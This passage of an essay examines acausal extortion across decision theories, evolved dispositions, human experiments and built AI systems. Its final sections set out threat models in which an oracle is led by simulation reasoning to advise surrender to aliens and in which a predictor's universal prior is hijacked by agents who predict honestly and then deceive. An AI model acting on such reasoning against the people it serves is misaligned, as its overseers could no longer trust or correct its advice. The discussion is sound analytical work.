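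The seller doesn't simulate or punish anyone, so her success isn't evidence that CDT agents would obey an acausal demand. But it does count against the idea that a theory with many expert supporters must be hard to exploit. Anyone who can predict a CDT agent a little better than chance has a reason to offer it these boxes.

### EDT and the termite letter

The standard case against EDT is called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives a version in which a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. It sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter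 explains all of this.

An EDT homeowner pays. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that her house is sound and refusing would mean that it has termites, and she would much rather learn that it is sound. But her choice doesn't affect whether the house has termites. The only effect of her readiness to pay is that the letter comes when her house is sound.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) has an earlier version that shows how much this can cost. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would lose it $150 million, and the sum demanded in the letter is $100 million. A program that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses about $100.2 million on average. A program that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average, all of it from the scandal.

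Defenders of EDT often answer such puzzles with the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent that knows its own motives already has the evidence its act would provide. That doesn't work here, because the letter ties the termites to the act and not to any motive. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) says the EDT homeowner pays even with perfect self-knowledge and even if she already knows that she is going to pay. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) concludes that anyone who can persuade an EDT agent that a bad choice goes along with a good outcome can make it do almost anything. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that EDT leads agents to manage the news in this way, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it.

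In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail" because the predictor didn't put the termites there. This is also the main difference between the letter and a simulated threat, since the letter-writer harms nobody, while a demander hurts copies that refuse. A CDT agent can therefore refuse to pay the letter-writer, because paying does nothing about termites, and still obey the demander. Both schemes, though, exploit a target that somebody has predicted, and the target's readiness to give in makes it profitable.

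Unlike the recipient of the letter, the target of an acausal demand also gets no message, which helps an EDT agent. As long as the agent doesn't know whether any copies of it exist, it is in the same position as someone facing Newcomb's problem with the opaque box still closed. Refusing would be good news, because it would be evidence that the demander foresaw the refusal and didn't simulate the agent, so the agent refuses. If it first becomes convinced that the copies exist, refusing is no longer evidence against them. It then gives in, just as an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes once it can see the million.

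### How refusing removes the motive

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more ordinary kind of blackmail in which CDT and EDT agents both pay. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor and doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

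Once the program is running, a CDT or EDT victim compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. The blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this. Either victim would have paid in advance for a way to commit to refusing.

An FDT victim needs no such device. She asks what would follow if her way of deciding led her to pay or to refuse on seeing the demand. The blackmailer would have foreseen her answer, and would have started the program if she would pay or left her alone if she would refuse. She therefore refuses, and so never receives the demand. A UDT victim reaches the same result by choosing the policy that looked best before any demand arrived.

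Both victims rely on the blackmailer's decision depending on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators working out the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one gave a different answer, so would the other. A demander that runs a faithful copy of its target is linked to the target in this way. If the demander has only a general impression that civilizations of a certain size tend to give in, one civilization's refusal won't change its plans. It is also unsettled how close a rough model must be to create the link. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full version of FDT would need to specify how similar two procedures must be, and they leave this to future work.

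The table compares the theories across these cases.

| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT or FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termite letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Blackmailer who starts the program only against payers | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Acausal demander who simulates only payers | Does what it expects itself to do | Refuses, unless already convinced that the copies exist | Refuses |
| Acausal demander who simulates and punishes regardless | Pays | Pays | Pays |

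### When refusing costs more than paying

A target doesn't know which kind of demander it faces. Suppose that a share *r* of demanders simulate and threaten it whatever its policy, and that the others do so only if it would pay. Suppose also that each demander runs so many copies that the target can ignore the chance of being the original. Paying then costs 10 whichever demander it meets. Refusing costs 50 if the demander threatens regardless and nothing otherwise, so it costs 50 × *r* on average. Refusing is better only if

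50 × *r* < 10,

which means that *r* must be below 20 per cent. With only nine copies for each original, the limit is about 22 per cent.

A UDT agent gives in when *r* is above the limit, so it needs an estimate of *r* to decide whether to refuse. Nobody has a sample of demanders from which to calculate one. The share *r* includes demanders that predict badly, enjoy punishing, or have resolved to threaten everybody in the hope that enough will give in.

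Yudkowsky and Soares do a similar calculation for their blackmailer, who demands $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the demand. An FDT victim therefore refuses, even after she has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that the running program is about to cost her $1,000,000. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent.

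The limit on *r* is the loss from obeying divided by the size of the punishment, so a demander can lower the limit by threatening something worse. If the punishment is 500 instead of 50, refusing is better only when *r* is below 2 per cent, and if it is 5,000, only when *r* is below 0.2 per cent. The calculation already includes the demanders that are encouraged when targets give in to the worst threats. Other demanders would make the threat anyway, and if the threat is severe enough, even a tiny share of them is a reason to give in.

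An EDT agent's limit depends on its view of self-locating belief. With double halfing and nine copies, the limit is again about 22 per cent. With thirding, the agent gives extra weight to worlds that contain many copies, so it refuses only when *r* is below about 3 per cent, or 0.025 per cent with 1,000 copies. A demander can therefore make the thirding agent give in by running more copies, but this hardly affects a UDT agent's limit.

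### Telling threats from offers

An agent with a policy of refusing threats but not offers has to be able to tell them apart. To apply the baseline test, it has to know what would have happened without the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats, observes that such tests rely on a vague idea of a "default option". The payoffs alone don't distinguish extortion from trade, because in both, two parties haggle over a payment that would leave each better off than if they failed to agree.

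*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with two people dividing $100. If one of them refuses to take less than $80, that seems close to blackmail, but holding out for $50 seems reasonable. A barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is simply charging for coffee, although all three are refusing to deal except on their own terms.

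One could define the default as what each party would do if it were pursuing its own interests and not trying to sway the other. Suppose Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. She would never press it for its own sake, so this is extortion. But some laws that most people accept also count as extortion under this definition. If a selfish person would by default walk past someone in an emergency, a law that punishes him for not helping is extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people accept such laws, and condemn extortion, because of how each practice affects the average person. That may explain people's attitudes, but it doesn't give an agent a clear rule to apply.

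An agent can also move the default by changing its own preferences. If it makes itself strongly averse to receiving less than $80, it will really prefer no deal to an even split. A demander could also make itself enjoy tormenting copies, then present its demand as an offer to give up that pleasure. To classify that demand correctly, the target would have to know why the demander came to enjoy tormenting copies.

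Simulated targets have an even less certain baseline. Suppose a demander switches off any copy that won't make paperclips. If the demander runs simulations only to get paperclips, the copy would never have existed without the demand, and the demander is offering it a longer life. If the demander runs simulated histories for research and would have let this one continue, switching the copy off is a punishment. The copy sees the same thing in both cases, so it could refuse a good offer that it mistakes for a threat, or give in to a threat that it mistakes for an offer.

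### Why capable agents may still clash

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks the usual arguments fail to show that sufficiently capable agents would all make fair demands and refuse unfair ones, and that nobody would therefore gain by threatening. He points out that insisting on a fair demand prevents conflict only if the other side independently adopts a compatible demand or adjusts to the one it faces. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

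He sees no strong reason to expect agents to arrive at compatible demands independently. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too hard. Competition wouldn't necessarily remove these differences, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent. Agents that have faced different rivals, or expect to, may each have learned to bargain well and still make incompatible demands.

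An agent that fixes its demand without looking at its rival's, so that the rival can't exploit it, has to allow that the rival may do the same. UDT doesn't solve this, because an updateless agent can ignore information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the news that its rival has already committed itself. When both agents do that, they are playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The more confident each is that the other will swerve, the more reason it has to drive straight, and nothing ensures that their expectations are compatible. A demander confident that most targets yield to unconditional threats may therefore threaten a target that is equally confident that demanders leave refusers alone. The demander then tortures its copies and gets nothing, although both agents chose the policy that looked best to them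 in advance.

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side starts with the division it considers fair, then makes further proposals that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. The two should reach an agreement short of outright conflict, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni answers with an example in which a paperclip maximizer expects a friendly AI to back down anyway. If the paperclip maximizer joins the procedure, the friendly AI no longer risks the worst outcome and may demand more, so the paperclip maximizer does better to stay out. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the paperclip maximizer had stayed out, which is hard to verify.

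Better prediction doesn't determine which agent gives in. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested that an agent could read its rival's code, see that the rival would reject a high demand, and lower its demand. DiGiovanni replied that the rival could equally read the agent's code, see a firm commitment to the high demand, and accept it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when both sides can simulate each other perfectly. It also reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other's commitments and has to adapt to them.

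If that argument is right, it favours the target of an acausal demand. A demander that simulates its target in detail will see that the target has a firm policy of refusing. The target can only guess at the demander's commitments, and a commitment the target never infers can't make it give in.

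## Whether evolution would produce agents that give in

Animals inherit not a decision theory but habits of fear, anger, trust and calculation that helped their ancestors leave descendants. A species still has these habits when it first thinks of acausal demands. Whether evolved agents would be naive depends on what those habits are, and on whether habits formed among neighbours still work against a threat from another world.

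### Selection within one world

The main reason to expect evolution to produce naive agents is that selection acts only on consequences inside a world. An animal that gives in to every bully attracts more bullies, loses food to them and leaves fewer young. But if an acausal demander foresees that a species will obey, it threatens copies it creates elsewhere, which does not affect how many young the originals raise. Before anybody had thought of acausal demands, individuals who would have obeyed them left as many descendants as those who would have refused, so selection could not favor refusal.

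Once a species starts obeying, the losses occur in its own world, where selection can act on them. Suppose obedient families raise 10 per cent fewer children than defiant ones, and children inherit the tendency. If the population starts evenly split, the obedient share is still about a third after seven generations and falls to one in a hundred after about 44, or roughly 1,100 years for humans. Even this slow pressure disappears if a government collects the tenth from everybody through taxes, because obedient and defiant families then lose equally.

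Selection pressure also has little to do with good reasoning. An original never suffers the punishment, so selection in its world favours refusing even demanders that simulate and punish regardless, although a selfish agent would do better to obey them.

A demander can't easily breed obedience into its copies either. If it ran a simulated species for many generations and punished every family that refused, the survivors would tend to obey. But the copies would remember a history of punishments that the original species never had, so the originals would know they weren't copies.

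### When like meets like

Selection can still favour behaviour that looks as if it follows one decision theory rather than another. Skyrms's *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) connected the evolution of behaviour in groups with the dispute between CDT and EDT. The connection appears when animals meet their own kind more often than they would by chance, for instance because relatives live close together.

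Suppose animals meet in pairs and each can help the other. When one helps, the helper loses 1 and its partner gains 3. Half the population helps and half doesn't. If they pair up at random, helpers average 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the others average 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so helping dies out. Now suppose helpers meet another helper 80 per cent of the time and non-helpers meet one only 20 per cent of the time. Helpers then average 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 and the others average 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so helping spreads.

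To get these averages, one weights each payoff by the chance of meeting a given partner, given one's own behaviour:

fitness of *B* = sum over partner types *A* of P(*A* | *B*) × payoff of *B* against *A*.

EDT's formula has the same form, with acts in place of inherited behaviours. An EDT player who knew the figures above would help, because her helping would be evidence that her partner was a helper too. A CDT player would reason that she can't change whom she has met, and would keep the 1. In this population, selection favours the act that EDT recommends.

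This result concerns behaviour, and an animal can help its relatives without weighing any evidence. The result also depends heavily on how much individuals tend to meet others of their own type. In the example, a helper's chance of meeting another helper has to be more than 33 percentage points higher than a non-helper's. Critics of this kind of explanation doubt that such strong correlation is common enough for the models to apply.

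Selection can't reward an original for what happens to its copy, even though the two are as alike as agents can be. The pairings that matter for selection must be between neighbours in the same world. Even a species that came to follow EDT in every decision would be only partly protected from acausal demands, because EDT agents give in once they are convinced that the copies exist.

### Anger and revenge

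The main counterargument is that evolved agents have dealt with threats for as long as they have lived in groups, and may have acquired a general disposition to resist them. Suppose that a thief can take 10 units from a victim, and that revenge would cost the thief 20 and the victim another 15. A calm victim who considers only what she can still gain won't take revenge, so a thief who understands her can rob her safely. If the thief knows that she would be enraged enough to take revenge whatever it cost her, he leaves her alone, and she keeps her 10 units without having to fight.

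The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions can serve this function, and Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In Collins's summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), anger makes people punish cheats even at a personal loss, and guilt keeps them from cheating when they could get away with it. Both emotions can persist because others who recognize them behave differently.

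Some thieves will rob an angry victim anyway. If a share *s* of them do, she loses 25 × *s* on average, since in each robbery she loses 10 units and spends another 15 on revenge. A calm victim loses 10. Anger is therefore better when *s* is below 40 per cent. The calculation has the same form as the one for a target that doesn't know what share of demanders would threaten it regardless.

In *The Affections and the Passions*, Hirshleifer (1993) argues that emotional agents can survive in competition with self-interested ones only if they gain materially, not just emotionally. An angry victim of theft meets this condition because she keeps her food. An agent that deters a distant demander, by contrast, saves its copies from being threatened but gains no material advantage over its neighbours. Selection could produce anger against thieves that extends to demanders as a side effect, but it couldn't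 maintain a separate anger against demanders.

A disposition to retaliate normally deters others only if they know about it. Pinker, in *How the Mind Works* (1997), gives the example of the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would have deterred an attack if the Soviets had announced it beforehand. People show anger in their faces and voices, and Frank argues that emotions are hard to fake. Collins is not fully convinced, since many psychopaths can appear trustworthy. An acausal demander that simulates its target in detail can watch what the copy does when the copy thinks of the demand, so the target's anger can deter it without being displayed, and faked anger can't mislead it. A demander that has only guessed at its target has much less evidence of how the target would respond.

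Pinker also describes defences that don't rely on anger. A delivery truck carries a sticker telling robbers that the driver doesn't know the combination to the safe, and a man who fears his daughter will be kidnapped can lobby for a law against paying ransoms. Like the driver, a civilization in which nobody has the power to divert a tenth of industry may be a poor target, even if most of its members would gladly obey.

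The theory behind Frank's account is disputed. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that he has to rely on "constrained maximization", David Gauthier's 1986 idea that a rational agent adopts a disposition to cooperate with others like itself and keeps to it even when it could gain by cheating. The article describes the criticisms of this idea as devastating and raises the question of how much of Frank's theory can survive without it. CDT and UDT are divided over the same issue, whether a good policy gives an agent a reason to carry it out. Evolution can produce agents that carry out their policies whatever the answer, since an enraged animal will attack whether or not attacking is rational.

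But evolved agents also feel fear, which often makes them give in. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes emotions as algorithms that weigh costs and benefits, often regardless of what a person consciously believes. Someone who knows that planes are safe may still be unable to board one, and people are disgusted by a dead cockroach they know is sterile. By analogy, a person might reject the argument for obeying a simulator and still be afraid to disobey, or might accept it and be too angry to comply.

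### People who refuse a bad deal

In experiments with the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and another either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but Reed and DeScioli note that responders frequently reject offers of less than half.

The strength of this disposition varies greatly between societies. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2001) compared 15 small-scale societies and found that average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent of the pot. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, where the average was lowest, responders rejected only one of 21 offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half.

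The rejections are evidence that refusal carries over to situations where it doesn't benefit the refuser. Milinski (2021) notes that disciplining an unfair partner can't bring later benefits in a game played only once, yet people do it. Someone who turns down money to spite a stranger might also defy a simulator. However, the Machiguenga results suggest that an evolved society can function with little of this disposition, at least towards strangers in an experiment.

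A responder in the ultimatum game also has much less to lose, at most a few days' wages, whereas someone who defies an acausal demand risks whatever punishment the demander can devise. And a low proposal in the game is an offer by the baseline test, since accepting it leaves the responder better off than if nobody had proposed anything. The experiments therefore show people refusing deals that would benefit them. People with this habit might resist acausal threats, but they might also reject beneficial acausal offers that seem unfair.

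Reed and DeScioli tested something closer to a threat. In their one-dollar online ultimatum game, the responder could first send a written demand and a short video of her face. The responder was an actress who demanded either 50 or 70 per cent and looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more if she looked angry. Her expression made no difference to the 50 per cent demand, which was believable anyway. So people offered more when they had a reason to think that the other side would carry out a costly threat.

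*Credible Threats* (2025) develops a theory in which communicated threats influence behaviour through beliefs and emotions, sometimes dramatically in settings where standard analyses predict no effect. The target of an acausal demand receives no communication and sees no face, so it has to imagine how determined the demander is. These experiments can't show whether an imagined threat would be more or less frightening than a stranger's scowl.

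### People who face extortion

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can extort without saying anything. The extortioner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, and takes a larger share of whatever the two gain over mutual defection. Suppose it takes three units of this gain for every one its partner gets. The partner still earns most by cooperating every time, but if it holds back enough to lose one unit, the extortioner loses three.

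In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. According to the Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful*, each person played 60 rounds without knowing that the opponent was a computer program. The extortionate programs scored more than each of their human opponents. But people refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own payoffs and lowered the extortioner's more, so the extortionate programs earned less overall than the generous ones. Hilbe and colleagues take this refusal as a sign of a strong concern for fairness.

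Other conditions favour the extortioner:

- When people knew that they faced a computer and had enough rounds to learn, they cooperated about as much with an extortionate program as with a generous one, and the extortionate program earned more.
- Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, let one randomly chosen member of each group replace another member after every ten rounds. Almost half of the players with this power became extortioners, and they made a substantial net gain.
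- In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the player who finished ahead received a cash bonus. Extortioners then refused to let their partners discipline them, and the partners gave in.

People resist less, then, when they can't hope to change the other side's behaviour. An acausal demander is more like the programs and the powerful players than like an equal, because it holds all the power over its copies and the target can't watch it change its mind. This suggests that a human-like target would give in more readily than the 2014 results alone imply.

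But all these players learned about their partner over repeated rounds and earned money each time they cooperated, while the target of an acausal demand gets no rounds to learn from. None of the programs in the experiments decided whether to play by predicting whether the person would give in. Resistance in these games reduces an extortioner's earnings after the extortion has started. The experiments can't show whether people would refuse in order to keep a demander from starting, which is how a refusal policy works.

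### How people answer Newcomb's problem

Surveys on Newcomb's problem test more directly whether people let a prediction of their choice influence it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 39 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes, 31 per cent favoured taking one, and the rest gave other answers, such as being undecided. In their 2009 survey, specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes by 61 per cent to 26. The public may lean slightly the other way. When Alex Bellos put the problem to readers of *The Guardian* in 2016, about 54 per cent of more than 31,000 voters chose one box.

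Large numbers of people fall on each side, so human evolution hasn't produced a settled answer. People trained in the subject seem more likely to prefer two boxes, but that may be because people who already preferred two boxes were more likely to specialize.

The survey answers don't show who would obey an acausal demander. A respondent who takes one box may be reasoning according to either EDT or UDT, and the two can respond differently to a demander who targets only those who would give in. Asking about the transparent-box version would help distinguish the two. The surveys also involved no real money and no threat, and *The Guardian*'s respondents were self-selected.

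### Belief in punishing gods

The closest human parallel to an acausal demander is a god who watches everybody and punishes the disobedient. Believers infer what the god wants without meeting it, and many give things up to obey it. *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (Purzycki et al., 2016) tested whether people who hold such beliefs give up more when no human is watching.

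The researchers recruited 591 people from eight communities, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers in Fiji and Vanuatu, and Tyvans in Siberia. Each participant sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. Before each roll, the participant silently picked a cup. If the die showed one colour, the coin went into that cup, and if it showed the other, the coin went into the other cup. In one game, the first cup was for the participant and the second was for an unknown person of the same religion in a distant place. In another game, the first cup was for somebody from the participant's own community instead. Nobody else knew which cup the participant had picked, so no individual could be caught cheating. But honest players would put 15 coins in each cup on average, so the researchers could detect cheating across a group.

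Participants who said their moralistic god punished more and knew more about people's thoughts and actions gave more coins to the distant stranger. Martin Lang and colleagues (2019) extended the work to 2,228 people in 15 societies in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*. Those who rated their gods as more watchful and punishing again favoured their own community less, and they shared more with distant believers in a second game where they simply divided the money.

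Both studies measured beliefs that people already had, so neither can show that the beliefs caused the behaviour. For example, people who are strict about rules may also imagine stricter gods. Experiments that try to change belief briefly have a poor record. In *God Is Watching You* (2007), Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had people unscramble sentences before dividing $10 with a stranger. In their first experiment, with 50 participants, those whose sentences contained religious words gave away an average of $4.22, while the others gave away $1.84. Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough (2015) repeated the procedure with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and found no reliable effect.

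If the association is causal, it supports one part of the case for captured worlds, which is that evolved agents can adjust their behaviour to an enforcer they have never seen, even in private. The absence of visible punishments does not seem to prevent this. Some religious communities have also asked for a tithe, a tenth of a household's income, which is the same share that the imaginary paperclip-makers give up.

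The comparison is weaker on other points. The participants gave up only a few coins. They had learned about their gods since childhood from parents, priests and neighbours, and a community can punish disobedience even if no god does. The conduct these gods reward, such as fairness to distant fellow believers, can also help a religion grow, so cultural selection can favour the belief. Making paperclips for a simulator wouldn't help a society in this way. Believers also usually think their god acts on this world directly, so they don't need an unusual decision theory to see a reason to obey.

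The religious case also weakens the argument from anger. Believers generally think a punishing god has a right to command and punishes justly, and they seldom see the god as an extortionist whom they should defy on principle. An agent that saw its simulators this way might never feel towards them the resentment that leads people to reject an unfair offer, even if it felt that resentment fully towards its neighbours.

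### Readers frightened by the idea

A few people have taken acausal demands seriously enough to be frightened by them. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a guide for such readers, LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. Explanations rarely help. The user replies with an exception that the explanation didn't cover, looks for reassurance about that, and then repeats the process. The guide treats this mainly as an anxiety loop, and suggests sleep, exercise, friends and in some cases a therapist. Its author had not seen anyone go from very worried to not worried.

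The guide describes people who worry, but it doesn't mention anyone who gave up money or changed careers to satisfy a demander. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody had "actually been bitten by" the basilisk. A frightened reader may also not know what the demander wants, and so have no way to comply. It's hard to tell from the monthly count how common the fear is, because the count leaves out people who worry in silence and there is no figure for how many read about the idea without worrying. The guide's author knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

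The guide's reassurance rests partly on human limitations. A target is worth threatening only if it understands the demander well enough to know whether the threat would be carried out, because a demander would prefer to have the target believe in the punishment without having to inflict it. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had this knowledge, even if they were trying to be blackmailed. A real demander would therefore have a reason to ignore humans, but humans could still obey an imaginary one.

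One commenter on the guide agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. But they worried about what would happen once people had built advanced AI, whether or not it shared human values, because the argument from human limitations would no longer apply.

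## Whether built agents would give in

A designer who would never obey an acausal demand can still build a machine that does. Anger and stubbornness can help evolved agents resist, but a machine has only the goals and methods of reasoning that its makers gave it. Makers who weren't thinking about simulators may have chosen goals or methods that a demander can exploit.

The machine itself does not have to be naive. If its only job is to forecast, it may forecast correctly and lose nothing it values, while the people who act on its forecasts bear the loss. Those people and the machine together behave as a naive agent, because their readiness to do whatever it recommends makes it worth simulating.

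### Goals that refer to the programmers

Writing down everything one wants from an AI is hard, so a designer might tell it to identify its programmers, model them, and do what they really want. But the AI never observes its programmers directly. It receives keystrokes and treats whoever most probably caused them as its programmers. As Yudkowsky described, a distant superintelligence can exploit this by running enough copies of similar AIs to make itself the most probable cause.

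Yudkowsky expects acausal demands to work by default on an AI that reasons about the causes of its sense data and has goals that a change of belief can redirect. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to use theories like UDT and to care what happens in its part of the universe. He advises caution about any design in which a belief about the environment can cause a catastrophe without a check that depends on something the AI senses directly. Such a check could be a switch wired to the AI. A distant superintelligence might affect what the AI believes about the switch, but only people in the original AI's world can press that AI's switch.

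The original AI is misled by its own model of the superintelligence, which does nothing to it directly. The superintelligence would prefer that the AI merely expect the copies to exist, since this would save computing power. But an AI with a good enough model would realize that the copies didn't exist, so the superintelligence would have to run them. That could still be worthwhile, since the copies would take few resources compared with everything the original might one day control.

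Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had also described the problem, regarded the extreme version as a failure of learning. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, he imagined an AI that is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation and keeps making predictions on that basis. He hoped that after the hundredth such prediction failed, the AI would learn the general principle that it isn't in one. If the AI made only a few errors, people could limit the damage by correcting each one, though he warned that the errors might occur in all its prediction systems at once.

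The reply on the page was that if a superintelligence is running a million copies, the AI's belief is correct, so a process that removes only false beliefs will leave it in place. A patient simulator could also leave each copy's world alone until the one decision it wanted to influence, so the AI wouldn't have a hundred failures to learn from.

### An oracle that ignores stakes

An AI can be vulnerable to capture even if its only goal is to answer questions honestly. In a story by Matolcsi, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilization is demanding territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely it is that, in ten years, their president will approve of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

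War would ordinarily be the better choice, because the humans would almost certainly win and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust. But the oracle has been thinking about Bostrom's simulation argument. Simulating only an oracle and its inputs, for just long enough to answer one important question, would take little computing power. There could be millions of simulated oracles for every real one in this position, so the oracle concludes that it is probably simulated and that the humans probably don't exist.

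The oracle then considers why anyone would run such simulations. A natural reason would be to influence real oracles, which will reason in the same way, and thereby the civilizations that rely on them. To work out what the simulators want, the oracle estimates which kinds of civilization arise across many universes. It finds that human values are unusual and the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators would probably want the aliens to gain power. They would therefore make the simulated president disapprove if the simulated oracle recommended war and approve if it recommended giving in. The oracle reports that giving in is more likely to win the president's approval, and the humans hand over the territory.

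A poor farmer on one of the lost planets objects that he is probably real, because nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that this would be a good argument if he existed.

The simulators may not need millions of copies. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the real president would approve of war and a 10 per cent chance that he or she would approve of giving in, while a simulated president always disapproves of war and always approves of giving in. With just one simulated oracle for each real one, the oracle estimates the chance of approval at 45 per cent for war and 55 per cent for giving in.

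Matolcsi thinks the disaster happened partly because the oracle gave a different probability of being in a simulation than the humans would have. Correcting this wouldn't be enough, because an oracle that took the humans' existence for granted could still conclude that everybody on Earth was simulated, since simulating one planet takes few resources compared with shaping the future of a universe. He thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability without weighting each possibility by how much depended on the decision. The humans can't easily fix this afterwards, because they can't tell from a single percentage how much of it comes from simulated presidents.

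Another example is humanity handing power to an AI whose job is to work out what the possible simulators want and then serve them. Simulators with quite different values would all benefit from this. A civilization that did so on an oracle's advice would be captured, even if none of its members had ever thought about acausal demands.

### A predictor that prefers simple explanations

The oracle counted simulations, but a predictor can reach the same conclusion by preferring simple explanations. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is a mathematical ideal of prediction that formalizes this preference. It considers every program that could have produced the data seen so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The probability of a string of data *x* is

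P(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* that print *x*.

A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore counts 1,024 times as much, however long either takes to run.

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that agents in other universes could manipulate these predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail:

1. A very short program can compute an entire universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading out one cell might take 16 bytes, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this kind.
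2. If such a universe runs for long enough, agents with goals evolve in it and gradually take control of it.
3. These agents realize that their universe is simple and that some of its cells are easy to single out. Whatever they write in those cells is the output of a short program, so it has weight in the universal prior.
4. They look for worlds where somebody is about to use the prior for an important decision. They simulate one of these worlds and write its observations in the cells, so their program predicts the data as well as an honest one would.
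5. At the decisive moment they write something false that will lead the decision-maker to serve them. If the question is which program to run next, for instance, they might supply one that contains themselves.

Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and later turn to deception without anyone writing the deception into it. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and agents who evolved there decide to deceive. This answers the objection that such a program would be longer than one that stays honest, and so would lose out to it.

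The agents try to outweigh honest programs by concentrating on the worlds that matter to them. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those using a version of the prior in which the agents' own universe has a short description. If only one decision in a thousand is important, they gain another factor of 1,000. Their combined advantage is a factor of a billion to a trillion, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. That would be enough to outweigh an honest program of otherwise about the same length, but nobody knows either program's length nearly that precisely.

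Agents in different universes may want different things, so their efforts could cancel out, but Xu thinks one simple universe might have most of the influence over any particular decision. A hundred equally influential universes could also avoid cancelling out by each acting with a probability of 1 per cent. If every civilization saw the danger and declined to use the prior for decisions, nobody would have a reason to manipulate it. This refusal policy fails if some civilizations don't notice the danger.

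A more basic doubt is that the universal prior can't be computed. Anyone making a real decision would have to approximate it, and a practical approximation would favour fast programs. That counts against a program that has to run a whole universe before it prints anything useful. The agents in that universe can't compute the prior either, so it isn't clear how they would work out what to write. If they simulate a world whose predictor is running their own universe, they are also simulating themselves, but more slowly than they live, so the simulation will never catch up with their present. Rough guesses about how the predictor works might be enough for them to influence it, but nobody has shown this.

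### A predictor that doesn't expect to be a predictor

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) partly retracts his earlier view that the universal prior's reasoning was correct and that nobody was attacking it. On that view, if the prior gave serious weight to being in a simulation, we should too. He changed his mind because the prior doesn't assume that anything is computing its predictions, or that its data come from a thinking being rather than, say, the inside of a star.

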